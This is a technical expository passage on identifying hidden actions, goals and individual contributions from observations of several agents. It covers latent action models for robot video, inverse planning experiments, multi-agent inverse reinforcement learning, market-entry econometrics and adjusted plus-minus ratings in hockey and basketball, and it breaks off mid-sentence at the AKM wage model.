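Real models are not linear, so the researchers also ran a swap experiment on LAPA, a latent action model for robot video. They used pairs of recordings with identical robot movements, but one recording in each pair had been edited to show a different robot body. The inverse model received the original first frame and the *altered* second frame. The forward model received the original first frame and the resulting code. If the code had carried only the movement, the forward model would have predicted the original robot in its new position. Its prediction instead resembled the altered frame, with the replacement robot in it.

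They scored the predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (in decibels), which is higher for closer matches. After the swap, the score for predicting the true next frame fell by 7.3 dB, meaning the squared error grew roughly fivefold. Scored against the altered frame, the same predictions came within 1.9 dB of the model's score when it had the altered video throughout. Switching to the altered video lowered the score by only 1.4 dB by itself, so most of the 7.3 dB drop must have a cause other than unfamiliar images. The obvious candidate is that the forward model was copying a picture it had received through the code.

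The same analysis explains why several known remedies help. The expected size of *ε* is the probability that the surroundings change, multiplied by how strongly the representation responds when they do. People training a model can't control the first factor, but they can reduce the second by using an image encoder that reacts weakly to backgrounds, such as the pretrained network DINOv2. Another remedy uses two recordings of the same movement in different surroundings. The inverse model computes the code from one recording, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame of the other, so details specific to either recording don't help the prediction. A third remedy trains the code to predict an additional quantity that the surroundings barely affect, such as the true action.

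On real robot video, the plain model's code left 42% of the variance in the robot hand's movement unexplained. DINOv2 features reduced this to 32%, paired recordings to 36% and action labels to 12%. All three also reversed the result of the swap test, making predictions closer to the true frame than to the altered one. But these percentages cover only the hand's movement through space. No model predicted the hand's rotation or the gripper's opening better than always guessing the average would.

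Lee and colleagues also list optical flow, the apparent motion of each point in the image, among the quantities that surroundings barely affect. That seems reasonable when the distraction is a colour shift, but much less so when it is another agent, because a passer-by produces optical flow just as the robot does.

Two further assumptions matter for scenes with several agents. The surroundings must evolve independently of the agent's actions, which fails if Bob watches Ann's hands and makes up her shortfall. The agent must also not choose its actions in response to the surroundings, which fails if Ann chooses her actions by watching Bob. The equations also don't determine whether *q* is Ann's effect or Bob's.

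### Cataloguing effects and leaving the actions for later

Nam and colleagues, whose two-step account of how actions become pictures appeared earlier, respond to this ambiguity by using an unsupervised model to produce an organised description of the visible effects, rather than to recover the true action. They then use labelled examples to connect those effects with actions.

The method filters the frames to keep edges and suppress flat colour, then subtracts one frame from another. It divides the result into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and assigns each patch the nearest entry in a learned catalogue of between 16 and 128 local effects, such as a small shift or a rotating edge. The decoder that reconstructs the motion also receives the current frame, so the catalogue entries need to record less about appearance. A second stage combines the entries and their locations into one latent action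 for the whole frame.

The catalogue transfers fairly well to new bodies. The researchers built one from videos of a two-legged walker and applied it unchanged to the cheetah. Reconstruction error rose by 49%, compared with 65% for a model that used a single code for the whole frame. On inputs that emphasise changes in speed, the increases were 20% and 58%, respectively.

They then compared their latent actions with LAPO's, using the same code size and labels. LAPO's codes were slightly easier to predict from the current frame, but a decoder translated the new codes into true actions with much lower error. Being easy to predict doesn't make a code useful for control, since a code that followed a looping background video would be very easy to predict but wouldn't help control a cheetah.

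The benefit to finished policies is less clear. With 32 labelled trajectories for training the decoder, the best version of the method averaged a return of 43.8 on the cheetah task, compared with 13.6 for LAPO with codes of the same size and 40.5 for FLAM, which gives separate codes to separate parts of the scene. The standard deviations for the new method and FLAM were both about 27, so the difference between them means little. On the walker task, all three averaged between 24 and 30. The maximum return on either task is 1,000, so none of these policies had learned to run or walk well. More labels helped the new method, which reached 60.7 on the cheetah task with 128 trajectories in one configuration, while LAPO stayed below 15.

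Nam and colleagues write that the codes acquire "action semantics" only through later supervision. For the two carts on separate tracks, their catalogue could list a movement on the left and a movement on the right. That would help, but someone would still have to say which movement was Ann's. For the shared cart, the catalogue could list only one movement.

### Masks, object slots and labels

When a model cannot work out which part of the scene belongs to the agent, a person can supply that information. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mask. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an off-the-shelf segmentation program traces the agent's outline through the rest of the video. The paper's method, MaskLAM, leaves LAPO almost unchanged but counts prediction errors only inside the outline. Encoding the background therefore no longer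 reduces the error that training minimizes.

They compared this with the main alternatives on two benchmarks with moving backgrounds, the Distracting Control Suite and a version of Meta-World (a set of robot-arm tasks). Action error is the fraction of the variance in the true actions that a linear probe does not explain. Return and success are fractions of what the expert policy achieved.

| Method | Extra guidance in training | Control Suite: action error | Control Suite: return | Meta-World: action error | Meta-World: success |
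|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | none | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAPO-Slots | division into objects | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| LAOF | optical flow and masks | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| MaskLAM | masks | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Masks and labels were the only guidance that worked on both benchmarks. The object-centred method, which divides each frame into "slots" for objects, matched masks in success on Meta-World but did worse than plain LAPO on the Control Suite. Its results probably depend on how cleanly the scene separates into objects. On the Control Suite, masks and labels gave almost the same action error, but the policies trained with labels achieved much higher reward. Fechner and colleagues suggest that codes trained on real actions work better when a policy reaches situations the expert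 never visited, but they did not test this.

The masks need not be precise. MaskLAM still had a lower action error than the other methods without labels when the researchers shrank or enlarged the outlines until they overlapped the correct ones by only about 40%. But the method does need the agent and the distractions to occupy mostly different pixels. A robot arm in front of a television meets this requirement. Ann and Bob's shared cart does not, because every pixel of the cart moves by the sum of the two pushes, so a mask of the cart would include the effects of both. Fechner and colleagues mention that separate masks might yield a separate stream of actions for each of several agents, but leave the idea to future work.

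*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't need the box. It compresses each frame into a short description, which is trained to identify its own frame among others taken moments before and after. The robot's posture helps with this because it keeps changing, while the wallpaper and the robot's paintwork look the same in all of those frames.

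Xie and colleagues measured how much of a code's response to motion came from the background. The background's share was 76% for LAPO, 40% for LAOM, 19% for MaskLAM and 9% for their own model. LAOM's share was still 25% with 128,000 action labels. Adding an optical-flow target to LAOM did not reduce its share, which was 44%. This supports the doubt about optical flow when other things are moving. On the hopper task, the new model's action error was 1.14, compared with 2.41 for MaskLAM and 0.78 for LAOM with 128,000 labels.

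They also tried the approach on six collections of real robot video, and it reduced an existing model's error on all six. An adaptation of MaskLAM failed to improve that model's discrete codes on five of them. Training with the true actions still works better. On the Bridge collection, it gave an error of 0.28, while the approach reduced the error from 0.75 to 0.50. Wrist rotation and gripper commands are still hard to recover.

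Without the box, the method relies on the agent being the thing whose appearance changes most distinctively from frame to frame. A second robot arm in the picture would also change posture, and its posture would be just as useful for telling frames apart. The training objective doesn't favour either arm.

### Learning from differences between people

All of these methods either add information about the agent or depend on the agent standing out. Schur instead studies what can be proved when the recordings identify who was acting but never what they did.

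In the earlier example, a television's channel keeps changing, either because the set is faulty or because somebody out of shot has the remote control. Suppose we have recordings of several viewers with the same set. If the channel changes equally often for all of them, the natural explanation is that the set is faulty. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, and the viewer's identity can affect the set only through the remote, then somebody must be pressing buttons.

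Video from one viewer is not enough to recover hidden actions. Schur proves this with a scene that has two possible next frames, each occurring half the time. The viewer could be choosing equally often between two actions that each always produce a different frame, or each action could produce its usual frame only three times in four and the other frame the rest of the time. Each frame occurs half the time in both cases, so no amount of video from that one person can distinguish them.

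With several viewers, the frequencies of the outcomes form a table *P*, with a column for each person. Schur writes it as a product of two unknown tables,

*P* = *T*Π

where each column of *T* gives the probabilities of the outcomes after one action, and each column of Π gives the probabilities with which one person chooses the actions. Everyone shares the same *T*, and that sharing is what makes progress possible. The theorem states that if the people differ enough in how they choose, *T* and Π can both be recovered, up to a relabelling of the actions.

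The relabelling could differ between situations, so that "action 1" meant pressing the button in one scene and leaving it alone in another. Schur shows that this cannot happen if the effects of actions vary continuously across a connected range of situations and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few labelled examples are then enough to determine what each label means in every situation. If the situations fall into disconnected groups, each group needs its own labelled examples.

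### How different the people have to be

Suppose that in any given minute a viewer either presses the button or leaves it alone. After a press the channel changes with probability 0.9, because the remote sometimes fails. Without a press it changes with probability 0.2, because the set is faulty. Carol presses in half of her minutes and Dan in 80% of his. The recordings then show changes at these rates:

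Carol: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55
Dan: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Somebody who sees only the two rates might propose a perfect remote and a less faulty set, with probabilities 1.0 and 0.1:

Carol: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55
Dan: 0.733 × 1.0 + 0.267 × 0.1 = 0.76

This rival account fits equally well but gives a different answer about who caused what. In it, 9% of Carol's channel changes happened without a press, compared with 18% in the true account.

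Many other accounts also fit the recordings. If "press" means whichever action makes a change more likely, the effect of pressing can be anything from 0.76 to 1, and the effect of not pressing anything from 0 to 0.55. Carol may never press, or may press in as many as 72% of her minutes. Dan must press more often than Carol, and in at least 46% of his minutes. The recordings therefore only partially identify the effects and habits. Observing two people who differ is better than observing one, but it doesn't give the full recovery that the theorem claimed.

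The guarantee doesn't hold here because Carol and Dan don't meet its diversity condition, which Schur calls "sufficiently scattered". Informally, this means that people's habits must spread widely over the possible mixtures of actions. With two actions, though, the formal definition requires the habits to span every possible mixture, so one person must always press and another must never press.

Schur's recovery rule, the conservative principle mentioned earlier, shows what goes wrong otherwise. It selects the account that fits the recordings with the actions' effects closest together. For a television with two outcomes, this means minimising the squared gap between the two effects. The gap is 0.7 in the true account and 0.9 in the rival one, but the smallest gap that fits is 0.21, with effects of 0.76 and 0.55. The rule would therefore select an account in which Dan always presses, Carol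 never does, the remote fails a quarter of the time and the set is extremely faulty. Every part of this account is wrong, even though it fits the recordings perfectly.

If we add Erin, who always presses, and Frank, who never does, their channels change at rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Any explanation that fits everyone must now have a gap of at least 0.7. The rule then recovers the correct effects and, from them, how often Carol and Dan press (0.5 and 0.8). Adding more people like Carol and Dan would not have made this possible, however many recordings they made.

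The condition is easier to meet with three actions, because nobody has to stick to a single one. Six people would suffice if each used one action 70% of the time, another 30% of the time and the third never, with every such combination represented. But for each action there must still be people who never take it. This is hard to check from recordings of a real group, because they don't include the actions. Someone who knows the group might be able to tell, or a modest set of labels might be enough to check it.

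An experimenter who can direct the agents has an easier time than someone who collects video from the internet, because the experimenter can add variety to the agents' behaviour. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, mix random choices into the behaviour of several expert agents and record every action. Since the actions are already known, they aim to recover how the environment responds. Their errors about its causal structure fell steadily as they added more randomness.

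### Whether identity acts only through the action

The other main assumption, the *exclusion restriction*, is that given the situation and the action, it makes no difference who acted. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they use an outside source of variation to isolate the effect of a choice.

The exclusion assumption is easy to violate. Suppose Carol and Dan own different televisions, and both press in exactly half of their minutes. Carol's set behaves as before. Dan's remote never fails, but his set changes channel by itself with probability 0.52, so his rate of channel changes is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76. The recordings are the same as before, but the difference between the viewers now comes entirely from their equipment. A method that assumes exclusion would attribute it to their behaviour.

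Richer observations allow a partial test. Suppose the recordings show whether the channel goes up, goes down or stays put. Each viewer then has three frequencies that sum to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. If there are only two actions and they have the same effects for everyone, each viewer's point is a mixture of the same two profiles, so all the points must lie on one straight line. If a viewer's point lies well off the line, either exclusion fails or the assumed number of actions is wrong. Points that line up are weaker evidence, because differences in equipment could happen to move them along the line. When the recordings show only "changed" or "unchanged", the points always line up, so the test cannot detect a problem.

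A more direct check is to have Carol and Dan exchange televisions. If the high rate follows Dan, his behaviour explains it, and if it stays with his old set, the equipment does. This assumes that neither viewer changes habits after the exchange. It also requires an intervention, which someone with only old videos cannot perform.

Suppose different people take turns at Ann's handle while Bob stays at his. If Bob responds only to how hard his partner pushes, the exclusion assumption holds, and Schur's *T* describes the effect of each push, including Bob's response. But if Bob eases off whenever he hears that Dan is on the other handle, whatever Dan does, the assumption fails, and the analysis would attribute part of Bob's choice to Dan.

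## Inferring the goals behind joint behaviour

Suppose a film of Ann and Bob's hands shows that she pushed the cart with a force of 2 and he pushed with a force of 1. It doesn't show why they pushed as they did. Bob may have seen that Ann wanted the cart at the third mark and supplied the missing unit of force. He may push with a force of 1 every time, in which case the cart reached her mark by coincidence. Or Ann may have wanted it at the fifth mark, and Bob held back so that it would fall short.

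Knowing his goal also helps us judge how much difference Ann made. If we knew he wanted the cart at the third mark, we could predict that he would have pushed 3 if she had done nothing. Observers therefore often infer agents' goals from their actions, then use those goals to infer what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

### Running a plan backwards

*Inverse planning* does this in two steps. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how an agent with that goal would probably act. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

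P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Real agents make mistakes, and if the observer assumed perfect planning, a single slip would rule out the true goal. The usual rule therefore makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action under that goal)

At *β* = 0 the agent acts at random, and as *β* grows it almost always picks the best action.

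On the cart, suppose Bob knows that Ann will push 2 and wants the cart to stop at the third mark. Each unit of effort costs him 0.5. If he wants to help, he gains 3 when the cart stops there. If he wants to hinder, he loses 3. If he is indifferent, only the effort matters to him. With *β* = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the calculation gives:

| Bob's goal | Chance that he pushes 1 | Probability of the goal if he pushes 1 | Probability of the goal if he pushes 0 |
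|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 88% | 75% | 6% |
| Indifferent | 28% | 23% | 40% |
| Hinder | 2% | 2% | 54% |

A push of 1 is good evidence that an agent wants to help, but standing still is poor evidence that it wants to hinder, because an agent that only wants to save effort would also stand still.

The prior matters here, as it did for the pushes. An observer who initially gave Bob an 80% chance of being indifferent, and a 10% chance each of helping and hindering, would put the probability that he was helping at only 28% after the same push.

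### Judging helpers, hinderers and teams

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They made 24 animated scenes in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. A small figure was trying to reach one of the two, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. A large figure could push the small one around and, in half the scenes, could also move a boulder. The researchers stopped each scene at several points to make 96 clips, and asked 20 adults whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering.

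Their planning model defines the large figure's reward as

*ρ* × (the small figure's expected reward) − (the cost of the large figure's own moves)

where *ρ* is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model has to infer both figures' goals together. For comparison, the researchers built a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures, and fitted its weights to people's answers.

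Overall, the planning model's correlation with human judgements was 0.83, and the cue model's was 0.77. The gap was much wider for telling helping from hindering, where the planning model's correlation was 0.73 and the cue model's was 0.44. Pushing someone towards a flower, clearing a boulder and stepping aside can all help, but they look very different. When the researchers fitted the cue model only to scenes without a moving boulder, its correlation on the other scenes fell to 0.42.

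People and the planning model sometimes disagreed. In one scene, the large figure nudged the small one a step towards the flower and then left for the tree. People called this helping, but the model did not, because the small figure was already so close to the flower that a helper wouldn't have needed to push it.

With three agents, an observer must also work out who is on whose side. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) showed 37 people nine scenes in which three hunters chased stags and hares. One hunter could catch a hare, worth 1 point, but catching a stag, worth 20 points to share, required at least two hunters to enter its square together. In the researchers' model, a hunter may plan jointly with others, choosing moves that maximise the team's total, or plan alone, choosing the best response to what the others are likely to do. Combining these kinds of planning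 gives structures such as one hunter competing against a team of two.

The model's probabilities that each pair was a team correlated with people's ratings at 0.90, and a single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and both people's ratings and the model's probabilities quickly changed. The model's predictions of the hunters' next moves also correlated with people's guesses at 0.74, compared with only 0.38 for a model without joint planning.

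These results support inverse planning less strongly than the maze experiment does. The hunters cooperated by converging on a stag, so a simple rule based on who was approaching whom might also have matched the team ratings. Shum and colleagues did not test such a rule, but they suggest using scenes with doors and buttons, where teammates need not move towards each other.

Both experiments measured agreement with human opinion, and a model can match people's judgements by making the same mistakes. Games with hidden roles, by contrast, have a correct answer. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had language models play a six-player game of this kind. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the spy receives a related one, such as "apple". No player knows who the spy is, not even the spy. In each round, every player truthfully describes their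 word in one sentence, and then the players vote someone out. The spy wins if they survive until two players remain or if the vote ties three rounds in a row.

The researchers compared three kinds of player. The first just described and voted, the second inferred the players' roles first, and the third also used a theorem prover to check descriptions for consistency. As spies, they won 9.58%, 13.75% and 17.08% of their tournament games. Each kind played 240 games as spy, thirty for each of four models against each of the other two kinds, so they won 23, 33 and 41 games. Chance could easily explain the difference between 33 and 41, but is less likely to explain the difference between 23 and 41.

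If each round had removed a player at random, the spy would have won a third of the games, so the other players detected spies better than chance. But a spy's win rate is an indirect measure of inference, since it also depends on how well the spy blends in. The only "intention" to infer was whether a player was the spy, which Quan and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They also used models from the GPT-4o generation, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

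### One behaviour, many rewards

In these experiments the observer chose from a short list of goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* needs no such list and instead estimates a reward function from the agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to every outcome or action. When there are several agents, each has its own reward function, and the best action for one depends on what the others do.

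The standard assumption is that the agents are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own behaviour. But this assumption allows a useless answer, in which every outcome is worth zero to every agent. No agent could then do better by changing, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that this spurious solution exists for every such problem.

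Excluding it by hand still leaves many others. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two sets of rewards for a pair of hunters, and both are consistent with seeing the pair hunt a stag together:

| What the hunters do | Rewards in game A | Rewards in game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2 each | 2 each |
| One leaves for a hare | 0 each | 2 for the one who leaves, −1 for the other |
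| Both hunt hares | −1 each | −10 each |

In game A, a hunter who deserts loses 2. In game B, desertion hurts only the partner, so even a slight extra reward for catching a hare would break up the hunt. An observer who has only seen the hunters cooperate can't tell which game they are playing.

Some ambiguity remains even with one agent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "potential", a value attached to each situation. Roughly, if we pay someone for entering a room and charge them the same amount for leaving it, with an adjustment for the delay, we change the rewards but none of their decisions.

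### One set of rewards, several behaviours

The opposite problem is that the same motives can produce different behaviour. Two bakeries, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to open in a small town that can support only one. Each pair of numbers gives Alder's profit first and Birch's second:

| | Birch enters | Birch stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder enters** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alder stays out** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

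If only Alder enters, neither firm wants to change its decision, because Birch would lose money by joining. The same is true if only Birch enters. So if we find only Birch in the town, we can't conclude that Birch had the stronger motive. Alder would have made twice as much there, but perhaps Birch announced its plans first, or both firms expected only Birch to enter.

There is also an equilibrium in which the firms randomise. Alder enters half the time and Birch two thirds of the time, which makes entering worth zero on average to each firm. Birch is then the only entrant in a third of towns, and Alder in a sixth. Birch enters more often even though it has less to gain, because each firm's entry rate must make the other firm indifferent between entering and staying out.

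Data from many towns help only to a limited extent. Suppose neither firm enters in 20% of towns, Alder enters alone in 50%, Birch enters alone in 30%, and they never both enter. Let *p* be the fraction of towns where Alder could profit by entering alone, and *q* the same fraction for Birch. Assume that the two firms' prospects are independent, that each firm knows the other's, and that they always reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises.

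A town stays empty only if neither firm could profit there, so

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.2

Alder certainly enters where only Alder could profit, and may or may not enter where both could. The same goes for Birch. Therefore

*p*(1 − *q*) ≤ 0.5 ≤ *p*
*q*(1 − *p*) ≤ 0.3 ≤ *q*

Together, these conditions put *p* between 50% and 71% and *q* between 30% and 60%, and the higher one is, the lower the other must be. At one extreme, Birch has good prospects in 60% of towns and Alder in 50%, but Alder gets every town that both could have served. So although Alder enters far more often, the data don't show which firm has good prospects more often.

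In general, an outcome must occur at least as often as it is the *only* equilibrium, and at most as often as it is *an* equilibrium. The economist Elie Tamer used bounds like these to study market entry without assuming how firms settle on one equilibrium, and he and Federico Ciliberto later did the same for airlines. This approach keeps every answer that fits the data, and *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) describes it as standard in the econometrics of games.

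An analyst can get a single answer by assuming that a fair coin decides who enters when both could profit, which makes *p* 64% and *q* 44%. But these figures depend on that assumption, and nothing in the data supports it over a rule that favours Alder. Records from more towns of the same kind wouldn't help, but records from towns where the law bars Birch would, because Alder's entry rate there equals *p*, provided that its prospects are the same as elsewhere.

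### The same agent with different partners

Many recent results replace exact equilibrium with a noisy version, the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. This excludes the zero reward unless the agents really do act at random. It also makes the frequencies informative. If *η* measures how strongly rewards govern choice, then

log(frequency of action 1 / frequency of action 2) = *η* × (average reward of action 1 − average reward of action 2)

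The averages are taken over the other agents' actions, so different goals can produce the same average. Suppose Ann works half the time, and Bob has to decide whether to push without seeing her. If Bob enjoys joint effort, he gains 2 from pushing when Ann works and nothing when she is idle. If he wants to cover for her, he gains 2 when she is idle and nothing when she works. Pushing is worth 1 on average in both cases, so he pushes equally often. If Ann starts working three quarters of the time, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. Once Bob has noticed the change, he will push more if he enjoys joint effort and less if he wants to cover for her.

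Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out how much a single equilibrium can reveal about the rewards when one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, the equilibrium gives *m* + *n* − 2 equations. If Ann and Bob were rivals with four possible pushes each, there would be six equations for sixteen unknown rewards. The rewards can therefore be recovered exactly only if a formula generates all sixteen from at most six unknown coefficients, and enough of the equations are independent to determine those coefficients. Otherwise the method returns a set of candidate rewards.

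Observing an agent in several groups adds equations. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others. For two agents, their model of Bob's total reward is

(Bob's own reward) + *λ* × (Ann's own reward)

where *λ* is positive if he is altruistic and negative if he is spiteful. If Bob helps Ann move the cart, he may want it moved himself, or he may want Ann to have her way. Pairing him with someone who wants the cart left alone would separate the two explanations. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two groups can identify everyone's own rewards up to a constant, if the groups make the agent's situation different enough. Three agents playing in pairs already provide three groups. The proof assumes that agents know what the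 others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone, so it would not apply to a Bob who likes Ann and dislikes her replacement.

They also used estimates from a single group to design agents meant to be more altruistic than those observed. Some of these agents worked against the others because the estimates did not separate the agents' own goals from their concern for one another.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, ask whether the recovered rewards are good enough to act on. They consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers choosing a patrol and poachers reacting. They prove that in some games, no method that only observes the follower's responses to one fixed strategy can reliably find a nearly optimal strategy for the leader, even with unlimited data. If the leader instead varies its strategy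 to learn about the follower, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves their algorithm's guaranteed bound on the leader's loss.

### Predicting what an agent would do elsewhere

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict its choices in a new situation, because those choices also depend on the agent's beliefs about cause and effect. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a single AI system under generous assumptions. The observer sees how well each decision turns out, and the system always picks the decision with the best expected result. The system's internal causal model also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it act.

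In their example, a system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Someone then wants to use it for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that agree on everything the observer has seen, but disagree about these new patients:

| Patients | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 | System's choice |
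|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| On the other drug, first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| On the other drug, second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Without data, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the system's model could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points. The observed behaviour narrows this range to between −40 and +80, which is still too wide to predict the choice.

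Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a decision after a known intervention. Loosely, this is easier if the intervention creates circumstances that were already common in the data. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from the system's past behaviour.

Their theorems concern one agent, but a change in Ann's behaviour is a change in Bob's environment. If Ann stood idle in many of the recorded runs, an observer may well be able to tell from them what Bob would do if someone bolted her handle. If she nearly always pushed, the observer may not be able to tell, even knowing exactly where Bob wants the cart to go.

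## Separating the effects of agents who act together

Many records list who took part in a joint effort and what the group achieved, but nothing about what each member did. Suppose a register beside the cart shows who was at the handles on each run, and nobody measures the pushes. Let *x*₁ be 1 when Ann is there and 0 when she is away, and let *x*₂ be the same for Bob. If each of them adds a fixed amount whenever present, the cart's movement is

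*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂

where *b*₁ is Ann's effect and *b*₂ is Bob's.

If Ann and Bob always come together, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal on every run, so the data determine only the sum *b*₁ + *b*₂. If the cart moves 4 marks, effects of 3 and 1 fit as well as effects of 2 and 2, and more joint runs cannot distinguish them. One run with Ann alone would, because the cart would move 3 marks in the first case and 2 in the second.

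### Partners who are rarely apart

Most real partners spend at least some time apart, which makes their effects identifiable but may still leave the estimates very poor. Suppose Ann and Bob each attend half of 1,000 runs, and the movement also varies a little for unrelated reasons. Only the runs that one of them attends without the other help to tell their effects apart. The more closely their attendance is correlated, the fewer such runs there are:

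| Correlation of attendance | Runs with only one of them | Variance of each estimated effect, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 |

The last column is 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation, for a model that also estimates a constant. At a correlation of 0.99, an observer would need about fifty times as many runs to estimate each agent's effect as precisely as with uncorrelated attendance. But the estimate of the two agents' combined effect has about half the variance it would have with uncorrelated attendance, so the errors in the two separate estimates nearly cancel when added.

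In ice hockey, for example, the traditional measure of a player is plus-minus, the goals the team scores while the player is on the ice minus the goals it concedes in that time. A mediocre player with excellent teammates can have a high plus-minus. *Adjusted* plus-minus tries to correct this by fitting an equation like the one above, with a term for every player on the ice. Macdonald (2010), in *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players*, fitted such equations to 798,214 shifts (stretches of play without substitutions) from three seasons of North America's National Hockey League.

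The twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin played for the same team. Daniel spent 92% of his minutes on the ice with Henrik, and Henrik spent 83% of his with Daniel, so each season Henrik played about 200 minutes without Daniel, and Daniel played about 85 without Henrik. Daniel's estimated contribution was 0.71 net goals per hour and Henrik's was 0.42, each with a standard error of about 0.33. These were the largest standard errors for any regular player. The next largest was 0.29, and the smallest for anyone other than a goalkeeper was 0.18.

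The gap between the brothers is smaller than the error on either rating, so it is no evidence that Daniel was the better player. The split between attack and defence looks even less trustworthy. It gives Henrik most of the credit for attack and Daniel most of the credit for defence, and Macdonald calls Henrik's defensive rating "strangely low" given how few goals opponents scored while he played. Goalkeepers had the smallest errors, partly because they share the ice with many different teammates and most of those at the top of the list had also changed teams.

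### What rating systems do with inseparable players

A team that wants to rank its players needs a number for each of them, including those whom the data can't separate. Analysts usually get one by adding a penalty for large effects. The most common method, *ridge regression*, minimises

(squared prediction error) + *λ*(*b*₁² + *b*₂²)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For inseparable partners with a combined effect of 4, the sum of squares is 16 for a split of 4 and 0, 10 for 3 and 1, and 8 for 2 and 2. Ridge regression therefore divides the effect equally, and also shrinks both halves slightly towards zero. It would do the same if Ann did all the work and Bob none. This is the "as little squared effort as possible" rule that earlier split the cart's movement into two equal pushes, and it rests on the same Gaussian prior centred on zero.

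Another popular penalty, the *lasso*, adds up the absolute sizes of the effects instead of their squares. That sum is 4 for all three splits, so the lasso does not favor any of them. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2012), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, note that when two players are always on the ice together, a lasso estimate will often set one of the two effects to zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the two penalties so that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave a model together. The choice of penalty can therefore determine whether the same records give two partners equal ratings or make one appear to contribute nothing.

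A regression penalty can get rid of some absurd results. In *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (2012), Macdonald looked at power plays, when the opposing team is a player short. Pavel Datsyuk, one of the league's best forwards, had spent 90% of his power-play time with his teammate Nicklas Lidstrom. Without a penalty, the estimates gave Lidstrom a contribution of nearly 4 goals per hour and Datsyuk a negative one. With ridge regression's penalty, the estimates were 1.37 and 0.77, which are more plausible. Ridge ratings also tended to be more consistent from year to year, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because an equal split between two inseparable players would be the same every year even if it were wrong.

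Ridge ratings are now standard in basketball. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, extends them to the 1980s and 1990s by watching old broadcasts of 2,179 games and noting every substitution. The ridge penalty guarantees a unique answer for every player, but Jacobs warns that someone who always plays with the same teammates may remain poorly identified despite many possessions. For players with fewer than about 500 possessions, the 95% intervals run from roughly −5.7 to +5.7 points per 100 possessions. That width comes almost entirely from the prior, so it reflects the analyst's assumptions about players in general.

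*Lasso Multinomial Performance Indicators for in-play Basketball Data* (2024) lists a related fault of ridge ratings, that they can overrate players who consistently appear beside strong teammates. If Ann's true effect is 4 and Bob's is 0, the equal split credits Bob with 2 only because he plays with her.

### Workers, firms and job moves

A player's effect can be hard to separate from the team's, as well as from a teammate's. When Gramacy and colleagues added an effect for each team to their hockey model, the rating fell for Sidney Crosby, a star on a strong team. It rose from zero to strongly positive for Dwayne Roloson, a goalkeeper who had played for four weak teams. If nobody changed teams, it would be impossible to tell from the records how much of a team's success came from its players and how much from the team itself.

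Economists meet the same problem when they study wages. A firm's average wage may be high because it pays generously or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. In 1999 the economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a way to separate the two, now called the AKM model:

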